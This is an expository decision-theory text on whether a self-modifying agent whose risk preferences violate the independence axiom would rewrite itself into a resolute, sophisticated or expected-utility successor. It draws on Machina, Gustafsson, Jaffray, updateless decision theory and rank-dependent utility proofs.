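Other answers appeal to habit. The psychologist George Ainslie described people who treat each temptation as a test of a private rule and resist because one lapse would make the next more likely. That can help a dieter, but not someone who will face the choice only once. Sceptics cite Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, in which someone offers you a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The money depends only on the intention, so tomorrow you will have no reason to drink the toxin, and knowing this makes it hard to form the intention tonight.

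These difficulties arise for a mind that has to persuade itself. An agent that can rewrite itself doesn't need its later self to agree, because it decides what that later self will be like. In Etchart-Vincent's terms, the rewrite is a precommitment, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and not true resolution. But unlike Ulysses, the successor would keep to the plan without being restrained.

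Machina's version of 1989 has no temptation in it at all. He argued that an agent which violates independence should not be expected to value its remaining options as if the rest of the tree had never existed, since its preferences never separated one branch from another in the first place. It should go on valuing each option as part of the original lottery. For the rank-dependent agent with a white ball at 9.05, the value of an option X is then

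V(89% chance of the orange-ball prize, 11% chance of X)

In the $1M tree this gives 1 for the sure money and 0.9901 for the gamble, just as at 8.55. In the $0 tree it gives 0.0121 for the sure money and 0.02 for the gamble. The agent has the same two options at 9.05 in both trees, but values them differently because it still counts what an orange ball would have paid. It keeps to its plan because it still prefers it at 9.05.

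Machina illustrated this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would have as much reason to toss again as she had the first time. But she tells him that he has had his chance. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, so a treat awarded by a fair toss is a different outcome from the same treat simply handed over, and she can satisfy independence over outcomes described this way. On this view, her refusal doesn't depend on caring about branches that are now closed. This is a good reply to the story, but it doesn't carry over to the $1M tree, where we have stipulated that only the three amounts of money matter.

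### Working out the plan

To be resolute, the agent has to find the best advance plan. This may be very hard, because under V it can't work backwards from the last choices (backward induction) as an EU maximiser can. If a choice between two options follows ten coin flips, an EU maximiser makes 1,024 separate comparisons. An agent that compares whole plans directly has 2^1,024 plans to consider, a number with 309 digits.

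In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) looked for methods that avoid this. His agents don't know the probabilities of some events, so they attach weights to the events themselves, in a formula that otherwise looks like V. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and the agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on either of the other colours. The agent can immediately accept a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow, plus a small bonus ε whatever happens. The chance of winning the 100 is exactly 1/3. Alternatively, the agent can wait until the coin has landed, then either bet on red with no bonus, or bet on black after heads and yellow after tails with a bonus of 2ε.

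A sophisticated agent knows that if it waits it will bet on red, so it accepts the immediate bet. But if it had waited and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have won in the same cases and collected an extra ε every time. Jaffray calls the agent's plan dominated because another plan pays more whatever happens, and he wants an agent that avoids all dominated plans.

His procedures treat the agent as a series of selves. They first assign several different sets of probabilities to the events and find the plan with the highest expected gain under each set, which backward induction can do quickly. None of these plans is dominated. The selves then choose among them in one of three ways:

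- Each self merely agrees never to make a choice that belongs to no undominated plan. This prevents money pumps, and the agent will never pay to avoid information, but Jaffray gives an example where the selves still end up with a dominated plan between them.
- Each self accepts any undominated plan that an earlier self prefers. This always produces an undominated plan.
- Each self accepts a loss of up to some fixed amount by its own valuation. This is more realistic, and it fails if every plan asks too much of somebody.

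Jaffray's aim is weaker than that of an agent rewriting itself. In the $1M tree neither plan is dominated, since the gamble sometimes pays $5M, so selves that only rule out dominated plans would be free to gamble and score 0.9901. With limited cooperation, the self at 9.05 would have to lose 0.653 so that the self at 8.55 could gain 0.0099, about 66 times less. The agent at 8.55 would make that trade, since its own V is the only one it uses. Even then, Jaffray's shortcut finds the best plan among those it has generated, which may not be the best plan there is. In a large tree, the agent can therefore probably only approximate the ideal that the dominance argument describes.

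### Agents that still care about what they have ruled out

Researchers on LessWrong reached a similar position from a different starting point. Under updateless decision theory, which they began developing in 2009, an agent chooses one policy for all the observations it might make, based on how good the policy looks before it observes anything. It then does what the policy prescribes for whatever it observes.

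*On The Independence Axiom* quotes a December 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where the observation came out differently. He thinks that reflectively stable agents, meaning those that would not choose to change themselves, go on caring about those worlds, so the arguments for maximising expected utility don't apply to them. His example is Yudkowsky's switch, in which the agent makes the second payment only because, after seeing the coin, it considers its remaining options in isolation. Garrabrant claims that a reflectively stable agent doesn't need a utility function, but not that it can't have one.

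This is the same move as giving up consequentialism, but Garrabrant ties it to self-modification. When someone doubted that trained AI systems would be updateless, he said he doubted it too, at least at first. But he thinks systems that can inspect and edit themselves might quickly become updateless, and that anyone who finds it plausible that they would develop a utility function should find this just as plausible.

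Several replies pointed out that updateless decision theory, as its proponents usually state it, does maximise expected utility, but over policies. Garrabrant agreed, and said that one could instead give the theory a ranking of lotteries that violates independence and have it choose the policy with the best lottery. An agent that did this would be a resolute agent with V. Wei Dai, who first proposed the theory, wrote in the discussion of the 2026 post that his work on it began partly from doubts about independence. His original version used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, which a note described as a placeholder, and as far as he knows nobody has replaced it.

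A standard example shows that an agent can be updateless without violating independence. Somebody tosses a coin and asks you for $50 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they pay you $1M, but only if they predict that you would have handed over the $50 on tails. Before the toss, you would like to be someone who pays, but once you have seen tails, paying gets you nothing. An EU maximiser choosing its policy in advance decides to pay. This satisfies independence, because the heads branch gives $1M under one policy and nothing under the other, so the policies have no common third lottery. The example therefore gives even an EU maximiser a reason to rewrite itself if it would otherwise choose afresh, but it gives no agent a reason to violate independence. Some commenters on the 2026 post made this objection to the claim that updateless agents violate the axiom, and they were right about updateless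 agents in general, though an updateless agent with V does violate it.

Vladimir Nesov replied to Garrabrant that coherence requires an agent's decisions in different situations to fit together. An updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so that decision has nothing to cohere with. Nesov accepts that this removes the argument for expected utility, but he thinks some kind of coherence matters and that any decision theory needs an account of it. Updatelessness lacks one, so he considers expected utility no more of a mistake than updatelessness.

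For the self-rewriting agent, this objection mainly describes what it would become. V ranks every possible lottery, but a resolute copy uses V only once, to pick the top-ranked plan, and then follows that plan. Two agents with very different preferences could therefore have identical successors if the same plan were best for both.

### The moment when the plan is fixed

One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* disliked resolute choice because it gives a special role to the time at which the agent fixes its strategy. That time can affect what the agent does. Suppose that at 8.00 somebody tosses a fair coin, and the agent gets $5M if it lands heads and faces the $1M tree if it lands tails. Judged from 8.00, the plan to take the sure money after a white ball gives a 50% chance of $5M and a 50% chance of $1M, and scores 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. The plan to gamble gives a 55% chance of $5M, a 44.5%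 chance of $1M and a 0.5% chance of nothing, and scores 0.995² + 0.55² = 1.2925.

An agent that rewrites itself at 8.00 therefore becomes a successor that gambles at 9.05. If it waits until 8.55 to rewrite itself, after the coin has landed tails, it becomes a successor that takes the money. Both are resolute copies of the same agent, with the same V. Garrabrant's argument suggests following the earlier plan, but the agent at 8.55 would lose 0.0099 by doing so. The dominance argument holds at each moment for the V the agent has then, but it doesn't determine which moment is the right one.

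### Ergodicity economics as a disputed example

*On The Independence Axiom* presents ergodicity economics, associated with the physicist Ole Peters, as a working example of resolute choice. In ergodicity economics, someone who bets repeatedly should care about how fast their own wealth grows over time, which can differ from the average over many people making the same bet. Suppose a coin toss raises your stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average result is a gain of 5%, but one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. So if you stake everything each time, you will almost certainly go broke in the long run. Staking a quarter of your wealth on each toss gives the highest growth rate.

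The post's author argues that this rule amounts to a different utility function for each kind of process: the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, and wealth itself when they add. The agent's preference between two gambles could then depend on what they are mixed with, which violates independence. It would still be safe from money pumps because it optimises its whole trajectory and sticks to the resulting plan.

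Commenters doubted that there was any violation here. One pointed out that an EU maximiser with log utility over final wealth would make the same bets when gains multiply, and would be nearly neutral about small bets when they add. Its policy changes with the environment while its preferences stay fixed. The author replied that the two agents differ because the rule is exactly neutral about additive bets of any size. The commenter answered that being neutral about a bet that could cost half your wealth is a bad way to make your wealth grow. Another commenter thought the theory breaks a different axiom, because it has no single way to compare an additive gamble with a multiplicative one.

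The doubters have the stronger argument. Independence is about lotteries over outcomes, and the author says that the rule values outcomes together with the process that produced them, so it isn't clear that the axiom applies to it. Another commenter noticed a more basic problem. To be an example of resolute choice, the agent must at some point want to depart from its plan and keep to it anyway. The person betting on the coin never wants to depart from the plan, because recalculating before each toss gives a quarter every time. The rank-dependent agent in the $1M tree is a much better example, because if it recalculates at 9.05, it will prefer to gamble.

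The post's main point is that an agent can violate independence and still avoid money pumps by keeping to its plans, which doesn't depend on ergodicity economics. The discussion strengthened the case for this. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated agents are not safe, and the author added a note agreeing and concluding that only resolute choice gives real protection.

### Acting against preferences or changing them

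Thornley also raised an objection that he credits to Gustafsson. When the resolute agent takes the sure million at 9.05, it either still prefers the gamble or it doesn't. If it does, it is acting against its own preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational. If it doesn't, it has changed its preferences, which does not defend the ones it started with.

Gustafsson, who develops both sides, argues that an agent's preferences already take account of everything it cares about, so nothing else could justify acting against them. On his view, having made a plan is not a reason to follow it now. If an agent has to acquire new preferences to escape a money pump, then the money pump argument against its original preferences succeeds. He adds that an agent's revising its preferences is an option the original decision tree didn't contain, and that this option could have drawbacks that make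 it not worth taking.

The 2026 post's author replied that the preferences of an agent like the one in ergodicity economics are always about the whole trajectory. They are the same at every choice, so the agent neither acts against them nor changes them. This description is consistent, and it is in effect Machina's. But it fits one of the successors that the rank-dependent agent could build, not the agent before the rewrite, which wants the gamble at 9.05.

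The dilemma is a strong argument about rationality, but its second half is not an objection to a prediction about what the agent would turn itself into. An agent that rewrites itself can change its preferences, and at 8.55 it considers only what lottery the new ones will produce. If Gustafsson is right that the original preferences were irrational, that explains why the agent abandons them, but the replacement need not be an EU maximiser, since the resolute copy scores at least as well. His point about price still applies. The agent will pay for the rewrite only up to the value of what it gains, which is $9,900 in the $1M tree, and this limit is the same for an EU successor that takes the sure money.

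The first half of the dilemma matters more because the successor might have reason to abandon the plan, not because the agent minds having an irrational successor. Suppose the successor still values the gamble at 1.653 and the sure money at 1, follows the plan anyway, and can still rewrite itself. At 9.05 it has an excellent reason, by its own valuation, to delete whatever makes it follow the plan. The agent can foresee this at 8.55 and prevent it in two ways. It could remove the successor's ability to rewrite itself or to depart from the plan. Gustafsson thinks it implausible that adopting a plan takes away a person's ability to do otherwise, but editing a program can do that. Or it could give the successor Machina's valuation, under which the sure money scores 1 at 9.05 and the gamble scores 0.9901, so the successor has no reason to abandon the plan.

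The second design is safer because it doesn't rely on a lock that the successor would want to break. It also lets the successor recalculate the plan if it loses its copy, provided it remembers the branches it didn't take.

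## The case that it would leave itself unchanged

The rank-dependent agent gains from a rewrite because it wants one thing at 8.55, will want another at 9.05, and knows this. An agent with no such conflict, or none that it can foresee, has no such reason to rewrite itself. An agent that does foresee a conflict may still leave itself unchanged if it would lose more from the rewrite than from the conflict. Some of the agents in these three groups make exactly the Allais choices.

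### Agents that value a tree from the end

Working backwards through the $1M tree gave the plan to gamble a score of 1.008, but the lottery it leads to scores 0.9901. That was a mistake only because the agent multiplies the probabilities along each path, an assumption economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. For an agent that rejects this assumption, 1.008 can be the right score.

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studies agents that satisfy compound independence instead of reduction. If such an agent prefers one lottery to another, it also prefers the first to the second as a prize in a larger lottery. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, describes how such an agent values a tree. The agent starts at the end and replaces each later lottery with its certainty equivalent, the sure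 outcome that it values the same. It then applies the same V to the one-stage lottery that remains.

In the $1M tree, the later gamble scores 1.653, and its certainty equivalent is about $3.6M if utility is linear between $1M and $5M. The plan to gamble therefore amounts to an 89% chance of $1M and an 11% chance of $3.6M. This plan scores 1.008 and the sure $1M scores 1, so the agent plans to gamble, and it does so if it is holding a white ball at 9.05.

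Plan and choice will agree in any other tree too. The score of the whole tree depends on the choice at 9.05 only through the value of the option chosen there, and V rises with that value. So the option that looks best at 9.05 also gives the tree its highest score at 8.55. In a longer tree, the same reasoning applies to each choice in turn, from last to first. No successor that would learn the same things at the same times can score higher than the unchanged self. This is the same kind of argument that favoured the resolute copy, but it reaches a different answer because the agent values trees differently.

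According to Segal's abstract, reduction and compound independence, together with continuity, imply expected utility, while either one alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. So two agents could make the same choices whenever all the uncertainty resolves at once, including in both Allais pairs, yet only one would want to rewrite itself. To predict whether an agent would rewrite itself, we need to know how it values multi-stage lotteries, which we can't infer from its one-shot choices.

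People may be closer to the agent that values trees from the end. Segal reads the experiments as showing that people often violate reduction but seem to satisfy compound independence. Dillenberger cites a 2007 experiment in which Yoram Halevy asked people to price four lotteries, some with two stages. About 60% gave prices that fit backward valuation, including about 40% whose prices fit a version of it that is not expected utility.

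### What backward valuation gives up

This agent gives up the principle that only final probabilities matter. In Dillenberger's example, r(p) = p² and the prizes are worth 0, 1 and 2. A coin flip gives the agent either 1 for sure or a lottery that pays 2 with probability 1/√2 and otherwise nothing. The lottery is worth (1/√2)² × 2 = 1, the same as the sure prize, so the agent values the whole gamble at 1. It values a single draw with the same chances of the same prizes at 0.853.

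Here the agent likes to learn the result in stages, but in other cases it dislikes doing so. Thoma and Weisberg's gamble, which gives equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, has a value of 5/9 in one draw, but 4/9 if the agent first learns whether it has won the top prize. Dillenberger proves that no rank-dependent agent of this kind can always prefer to learn everything at once, unless it is an expected-utility maximiser.

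The effect can be very large. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of $1M in a single draw is worth 0.25, on a scale where $1M is worth 1. If the agent instead gets up to ten draws, each with about a 6.7% chance of winning the $1M, its overall chance is still 50%. But squaring makes each small chance almost negligible, so the agent values the ten draws at only 0.044. With a hundred draws, the value falls to about 0.005. Dillenberger also finds that, for a broad class of other preferences, some way of splitting a lottery into stages makes it worth hardly more than its worst prize.

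Such an agent would pay a lot not to hear the interim results. A successor built to ignore them would in effect face one draw instead of ten, so the agent may have a reason to change what it notices, even though it has no reason to change how it chooses. In an experiment that Dillenberger describes, investors whose investment was fixed for three periods invested less if they knew they would get a statement after each period.

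If the agent works backward from the end of Gustafsson's coin tree, the plan to make the usual Allais choices scores 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.265, and the plan to make the opposite choice in each pair scores 0.257. The two plans give the same final probabilities, but the agent would give up a dollar in every outcome to follow the first because it scores higher.

This is hard to defend if, as we have stipulated, only the three amounts of money matter. But the agent would not see this as a loss, and it would rewrite itself only if the change appealed to it. Gustafsson's money pump for the $1M tree also fails against the agent, which values leaving the second offer open at 1.008 and so refuses to pay the fee that would close off that offer.

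### Agents that foresee no conflict

A naive agent has no reason to alter itself because it doesn't know that its plans and choices conflict. This is probably the least durable reason for staying the same. An agent stops being naive once it discovers the conflict, which it will do if it keeps a record of its plans and choices. An agent that can edit its own decision rule can presumably also discover the conflict by running the rule on the 9.05 choice.

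Other agents are right to expect no conflict, because they already adjust their preferences in a way that keeps them to their plans. In *Who Are I*, a survey of conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves, He and Zhou (2021) repeat Machina's point that most discussions assume an agent will apply the same V afresh at every later time. They note that few studies have examined how people's preferences actually change over time.

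An agent whose later preferences took exactly the right form would never want to leave its plan. But this condition is hard to meet if those preferences must also be rank-dependent. He and Zhou report that, in a standard model of the stock market, an investor's later selves can all be rank-dependent and all agree with its first plan only if its weighting function comes from one particular family. The function's parameter must also move in step with the investor's risk aversion and the market's reward for risk. Somebody could design an agent like this, but it is unlikely to arise by accident.

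An agent can also have no conflict because of the choices it expects to face. For example, it might make them all before any uncertainty resolves. Or all the uncertainty might resolve before it chooses, so that it only chooses between sure outcomes. Any rank-dependent agent prefers the better of two sure outcomes both before and after the uncertainty resolves.

The $0 tree is a less obvious case. When r is a power of p, the agent never departs from a plan if every branch it has left behind would have paid the worst outcome. A contestant in a knockout tournament with a single prize is in this position, because losing any earlier match would have paid nothing. A large enough consolation prize brings the conflict back, as the $1M for an orange ball does in the $1M tree.

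The agent must be confident that it will face only such choices. As we saw, even a 10% chance of facing the $1M tree, with $1M otherwise, leaves the unchanged agent 0.0019 worse off. It would accept a free rewrite to avoid that loss.

### When the rewrite costs more than it saves

In practice a rewrite is unlikely to be free. In the $1M tree, an agent that would have to spend more than $9,900 to rewrite itself should stay as it is.

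The rewrite might also go wrong. Suppose it has probability q of ruining the agent, which then gets nothing, and that otherwise the successor takes the sure million. The rewrite then scores (1 − q)², which is better than 0.9901 only if q is below about 0.005. The agent's pessimism gives it a reason to rewrite itself, but also makes it more cautious about doing so. An agent that weighted the risk in proportion to its probability, and gained the same amount from a successful rewrite, would accept a probability of ruin nearly twice as high.

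If a failed rewrite merely left the agent as it was, rewriting would be worth trying at almost any chance of success. Much of the case for leaving itself unchanged therefore depends on whether the agent can test the new version and go back to the old one.

Somebody else might also offer the same protection more cheaply. Etchart-Vincent argues that money pumps may not be a serious problem, partly because competition among exploiters should push what each can extract close to zero. The same reasoning applies to the fee in Gustafsson's money pump. If many people were willing to shut off the second offer, the agent could secure almost the whole million for a few pennies and would not need to alter itself. This works only where somebody else can remove the tempting option.

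### The investor that looks like an expected-utility maximiser

A sophisticated agent foresees the conflict and plans around it without changing itself. Hu and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such an agent would behave. Their investor can trade continuously until a fixed date, and values its wealth on that date by a rank-dependent formula. It can't bind its later selves, so it looks for an equilibrium strategy, which no later self would gain by briefly abandoning if the selves after it kept to it.

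Robert Merton solved the same problem for an EU investor in 1969. How much risk that investor takes depends on its utility function and the market price of risk, the extra return the market offers per unit of risk. Hu and colleagues found that the rank-dependent investor's final wealth has the same form as in Merton's solution, except that a factor λ multiplies the market price of risk. The factor depends on the weighting function and the market but not on u.

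In the worked example, the weighting function exaggerates small chances of both very good and very bad results, and λ is ½ throughout. An investor with the utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx), where a higher α means more aversion to risk, always puts exactly half as much money into risky assets as an expected-utility investor with the same u. Any strictly convex weighting function r, which is the pessimistic kind, also makes λ less than 1.

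Hu and colleagues call the investor "indistinguishable" from an EU maximiser in a market with the adjusted price of risk. Their formulas also imply that, in the actual market, an investor with constant λ chooses like an EU maximiser whose marginal utility is u′ raised to the power 1/λ. In the worked example, this means replacing α with 2α, so someone who saw only its trades would take the investor for an EU maximiser twice as averse to risk.

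If λ changes over time, no utility function over final wealth produces the same trades in the actual market. An expected-utility investor's final wealth depends only on a weighted sum of the market's shocks, with each shock weighted in proportion to the price of risk at that moment. A changing λ alters those weights.

An agent can therefore look like an EU maximiser without having rewritten itself, so this behaviour in an advanced agent would not show that it had given up its original preferences. The result doesn't show that the investor carries out its best advance plan, since an equilibrium strategy only has to be one no later self will abandon. Hu and colleagues also do not rule out other equilibria.

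He, Jiang and Kou (2021), in *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, point out that this kind of equilibrium is unusual because it assumes that later selves will hold the same number of dollars in risky assets even if an earlier departure has left them richer or poorer. The more common assumption is that they will follow the same rule, such as investing 10% of whatever they have. In the worked example with exponential utility, the two assumptions give the same result, because the amount invested doesn't depend on wealth.

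### Whether sophistication is good enough

He and Zhou compare naive and sophisticated agents with precommitted ones, which choose the best strategy at the start and stick to it, as a resolute agent does. They think it is hard, and perhaps not meaningful, to say which is best, because there is no single criterion for comparing them.

Sophisticated agents do not always do better than naive ones. He and Zhou cite a 1999 result by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin about people who give too much weight to immediate rewards. When these people choose when to take a reward, the sophisticated ones are more inclined to take it too early, and can do worse in the long run than the naive ones.

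He and colleagues found the opposite for an investor who wants the highest possible median wealth at a fixed date. Maximizing the median is an extreme case of rank-dependent weighting, in which r jumps from 0 to 1 at a probability of one half. The naive investor takes unlimited risk as the date approaches, and its median wealth is always lower than the sophisticated investor's. The precommitted investor may hold arbitrarily large amounts of risky assets, and its final wealth is capped. He and colleagues therefore prefer the sophisticated investor's equilibrium strategy to both.

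But the investor they describe cares only about the median, and by definition the precommitted strategy gives the highest median when judged from the start. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself has a single criterion, its present V, and no strategy beats precommitment under that criterion.

The main objection to leaving a sophisticated agent unchanged is that, as Etchart-Vincent notes, sophistication is a second-best procedure and can even lead to a plan that another plan beats in every outcome. This happens to the rank-dependent agent in the coin tree, where it scores 0.3050 instead of 0.3080 and also loses the dollar.

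The loss can be much larger than this. He and Zhou report work by Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack on a gambler who exaggerates small probabilities and can stop at any time. Among strategies that stop at a fixed gain or a fixed loss, the only equilibrium under reasonable assumptions is to stop immediately. A gambler like this who foresees their own behaviour never starts, however attractive a plan to gamble and then stop may look at first.

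Some agents may have no equilibrium. He and colleagues also considered investors who maximise a point in the distribution of their final wealth other than the median, and looked for equilibria in which the amount invested is a linear function of wealth. For points below the median, the only such equilibrium is to take no risk, and for points above it there is none.

A rewrite would let the agent follow the better plan, so its inability to do so beforehand is no reason to stay unchanged. A better reason is that the later self matters too. In the $1M tree, a resolute successor leaves the later self worse off by 0.653 on its own valuation. This happens only when the ball is white, so the average loss is about 0.072, seven times what the agent gains by its valuation at 8.55. An agent that gave its later valuations equal weight might well leave itself unchanged, but the agent here counts only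 its present V.

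## Whether an expected-utility successor can carry out the agent's best plan

A resolute copy carries out the best advance plan, so no successor can score higher. An EU successor can match it only if some utility function leads to the same choices. Finding one is easy in the $1M tree, where any function that makes $5M less than 1.1 times as good as $1M works. In a larger tree, the same function has to lead to the right choice at every decision point.

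Whether some utility function would make the successor carry out the agent's best plan depends mostly on the shape of r. A pessimist, whose r is convex, can always find one. An optimist, whose r is concave, sometimes can't, because its best plan may be to gamble a certain fraction of the time, and no utility function makes an agent do that. The proofs and worked numbers below are this reference's own unless a source is named.

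### The local utility function

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that much of expected utility theory survives if you drop independence and assume only that preferences are smooth, so that V changes gradually as the probabilities change. Just as a short enough piece of a smooth curve looks straight, V is almost linear in the probabilities for lotteries close to any starting lottery. A valuation that is linear in the probabilities is an expected utility, so every lottery has a local utility function whose expectation ranks small changes to that lottery as V does. This function is the same at every lottery only if the agent is an EU maximiser.

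For the rank-dependent agent, suppose we move a tiny probability ε from one outcome up to the next better one, x. The chance of getting at least x rises by ε and nothing else changes. V therefore rises by ε times the slope of r at that chance, times the step in utility. So the local utility function u* has these steps:

u*(xᵢ) − u*(xᵢ₋₁) = r′(probability of at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

If outcomes are amounts of money that can vary continuously, the slope of u* at x is r′(p) × u′(x), where p is the probability of getting at least x.

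With r(p) = p², the slope r′(p) is 2p. For a lottery with an 89% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing, the step from nothing to $1M is 2 × 0.99 × 1 = 1.98, and the step from $1M to $5M is 2 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.20. Near this lottery, the agent behaves like an EU maximiser for which $5M is only about 1.101 times as good as $1M, although under its own u it is twice as good.

The local utility function is reliable only for small changes. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, warns that its ranking will usually differ somewhat from V's even among lotteries close to the starting point, as with any linear approximation to a curve. You can recover V exactly by adding up the small changes along a path from one lottery to another, but this requires a new utility function at every point, and an EU successor has only one.

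### Why rank-dependent preferences are less smooth than Machina assumed

Machina's 1982 paper assumes Fréchet differentiability, a strong kind of smoothness. It requires the linear approximation to hold however you approach a lottery, including by changing the amounts it pays while the probabilities stay fixed. Rank-dependent agents' preferences don't meet this requirement.

For example, suppose a fair coin pays the same prize on heads and on tails. With r(p) = p², adding a small utility t to either prize alone raises V by t/4, because r(½) = ¼. For a smooth valuation the two effects would add up to t/2, but adding t to both prizes raises V by t. This happens because an outcome's weight stays the same as the outcome improves, then changes suddenly when it overtakes another one. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, calls this ad hoc and considers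 it the main weakness of the rank-dependent formula.

*On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption* shows that smooth preferences make an agent almost indifferent to very small risks, so that it buys full insurance only when the price of extra cover is fair. By contrast, with r(p) = p² and utility linear in money, the agent that turned down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299 would also turn down an even chance of losing $1 or winning $2.99.

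Chew, Karni and Safra (1987), in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities*, found that many of Machina's results need only a weaker kind of smoothness. As Machina (2000) explains in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, they showed that a rank-dependent V never has the stronger kind unless r(p) = p, but if r has a slope everywhere, V still changes smoothly when only the probabilities vary. The local utility function then exists at every lottery with finitely many outcomes. It has a kink at each amount the lottery might pay, because the chance of getting at least x drops there. For a pessimist, its slope falls at each kink.

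A self-rewriting agent needs only the weaker kind, because the possible outcomes of its decision tree are fixed and its plans differ only in the probabilities they give to those outcomes.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2014), in *A New Look at Local Expected Utility*, also use the weaker kind of derivative, which needs only the rate at which V changes as a little of one lottery is mixed into another. They prove that all of an agent's local utility functions rank one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the agent keeps that ranking after both are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportion. So the local utility functions together describe the part of the agent's preferences that already satisfies independence.

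In the running example, the utility functions all assign $5M between 1 and 2 times the utility of $1M. The agent therefore prefers $1M for sure to a 50% chance of $5M, whatever both options are mixed with. Its preference between $1M and a 10/11 chance of $5M depends on the mixture, which is why the Allais choices are possible.

### A pessimist can always use an expected-utility successor

Suppose r is convex, and let P be the lottery that the best advance plan produces. The successor's utility function will be u*, the local utility function at P. Let Q be the lottery from any other plan the agent could follow. For each outcome xᵢ, let aᵢ be the probability that P gives at least xᵢ, and bᵢ the probability that Q does.

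1. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so r(bᵢ) ≥ r(aᵢ) + r′(aᵢ)(bᵢ − aᵢ).
2. Multiply this by the step u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁), which is positive, and add up over all the outcomes. The r terms add up to V(Q) − V(P). The other terms add up to the expected u* of Q minus the expected u* of P, because an expected utility is a sum of steps, each multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. So V(Q) − V(P) is at least as great as that difference in expected u*.
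3. P comes from the best plan, so V(Q) − V(P) is zero or negative. The difference in expected u* must then be zero or negative too.

No available plan has a higher expected u* than the best plan, and an EU maximiser never departs from its plans. A successor with u* can therefore follow the best plan through the whole tree and achieve V(P), the same value as the resolute copy.

If r is strictly convex, as p² is, the inequality in step 1 is strict whenever aᵢ and bᵢ differ. Any plan that leads to a different lottery then has a strictly lower expected u*, so the successor prefers the best plan even if V ranks the two as equal.

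The proof works because V is convex, so its linear approximation at P never overestimates it. For a general V, the approximation might be too high in some places and too low in others. Wakker gives a short proof that a rank-dependent V is convex in the probabilities if and only if r is convex. If r is convex, V is too, because mixing two lotteries mixes their chances of reaching each utility level. Conversely, if the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a lottery that gives the best with probability p and otherwise the worst has a V of r(p), so r is convex if V is.

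If r has a corner, any slope between the slopes on either side works. If r becomes vertical at p = 1, it has no finite slope there, but with finitely many plans a steep enough slope gives the same result.

### Checking it on the two trees

For the running agent, the local utility function rises between $0 and $1M in proportion to the chance of getting at least $1M, and between $1M and $5M in proportion to the chance of getting $5M. If we fix u*($0) = 0 and u*($1M) = 1, then u*($5M) is 1 plus the ratio of the chance of getting $5M to the chance of getting at least $1M. The third row below is a pooled problem, in which the agent will face the $1M tree or the $0 tree with probability ½ each.

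| Problem | Best plan after a white ball | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | u*($5M) | Expected u* of the gamble at 9.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1M tree | Take $1M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.909 |
| $0 tree | Gamble | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.818 |
| Pooled | Take $1M in both trees | 0.555 | 0 | 1 | 0.909 |

The sure million is always worth 1 to the successor, so it takes the money in the first and third problems and gambles in the second, carrying out the agent's best plan each time.

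The pooled problem gives the same final probabilities as Gustafsson's coin tree without the dollar, so its plans have the same scores: 0.3080 for always taking the sure money, 0.3070 for always gambling, and 0.3050 for each of the two plans that gamble in only one tree.

Those two plans do worst because each produces the same lottery as tossing a fair coin to decide between always taking the money and always gambling. In all three cases, the overall chance of gambling after a white ball is halfway between never and always. A convex V never assigns a mixture a higher value than the weighted average of its parts' values, which is 0.3075 here. A pessimist therefore gains nothing by acting differently in the two trees. The same argument works if one tree is more likely than the other, although the probabilities affect which choice is best.

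This removes an apparent obstacle to the EU successor. The successor faces the same options at 9.05 in both trees, so it must make the same choice in both, while the agent's Allais choices seem to require different ones. But an agent that doesn't yet know which tree it will face does not want a successor that makes the Allais choices.

The agent must build its successor from the local utility function at its best lottery, which here is the sure million. Without a rewrite, it will gamble in the $1M tree. The local utility function at the lottery it is currently heading for puts $5M at about 1.101, so the gamble is worth 10/11 × 1.101, or about 1.001, and a successor with that function also gambles. That successor scores 0.9901, so the agent gains nothing from the rewrite. The function at the sure million values the gamble at 0.909, so a successor with that function makes the right choice.

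The function for the sure million also assigns $5M a utility of exactly 1, the same as $1M, because r′(0) = 0 and the best plan never yields $5M. The successor would therefore be indifferent if someone unexpectedly offered it $5M in place of its million. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the plans that the agent took into account. The agent can remove the indifference by assigning $5M any utility above 1 and below 1.1, which doesn't change the planned choice.

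### Searching over utility functions

The agent needs the best plan to work out u*, but it can also search in the opposite direction. For each utility function it tries, it finds the plan that an EU maximiser with that function would follow and scores the plan's lottery on V. By the proof, this search is sure to find the best plan.

In the earlier example, an agent facing ten coin flips and then a choice between two options had 2^1,024 plans to compare. If the only outcomes are $0, $1M and $5M, the agent needs to vary only one number, u*($5M), between 1 and 2. As this number rises, the successor's choice on each of the 1,024 branches switches at most once, from the option with the lower chance of $5M to the one with the higher chance. The search therefore produces at most 1,025 different plans, and the agent can score all of them.

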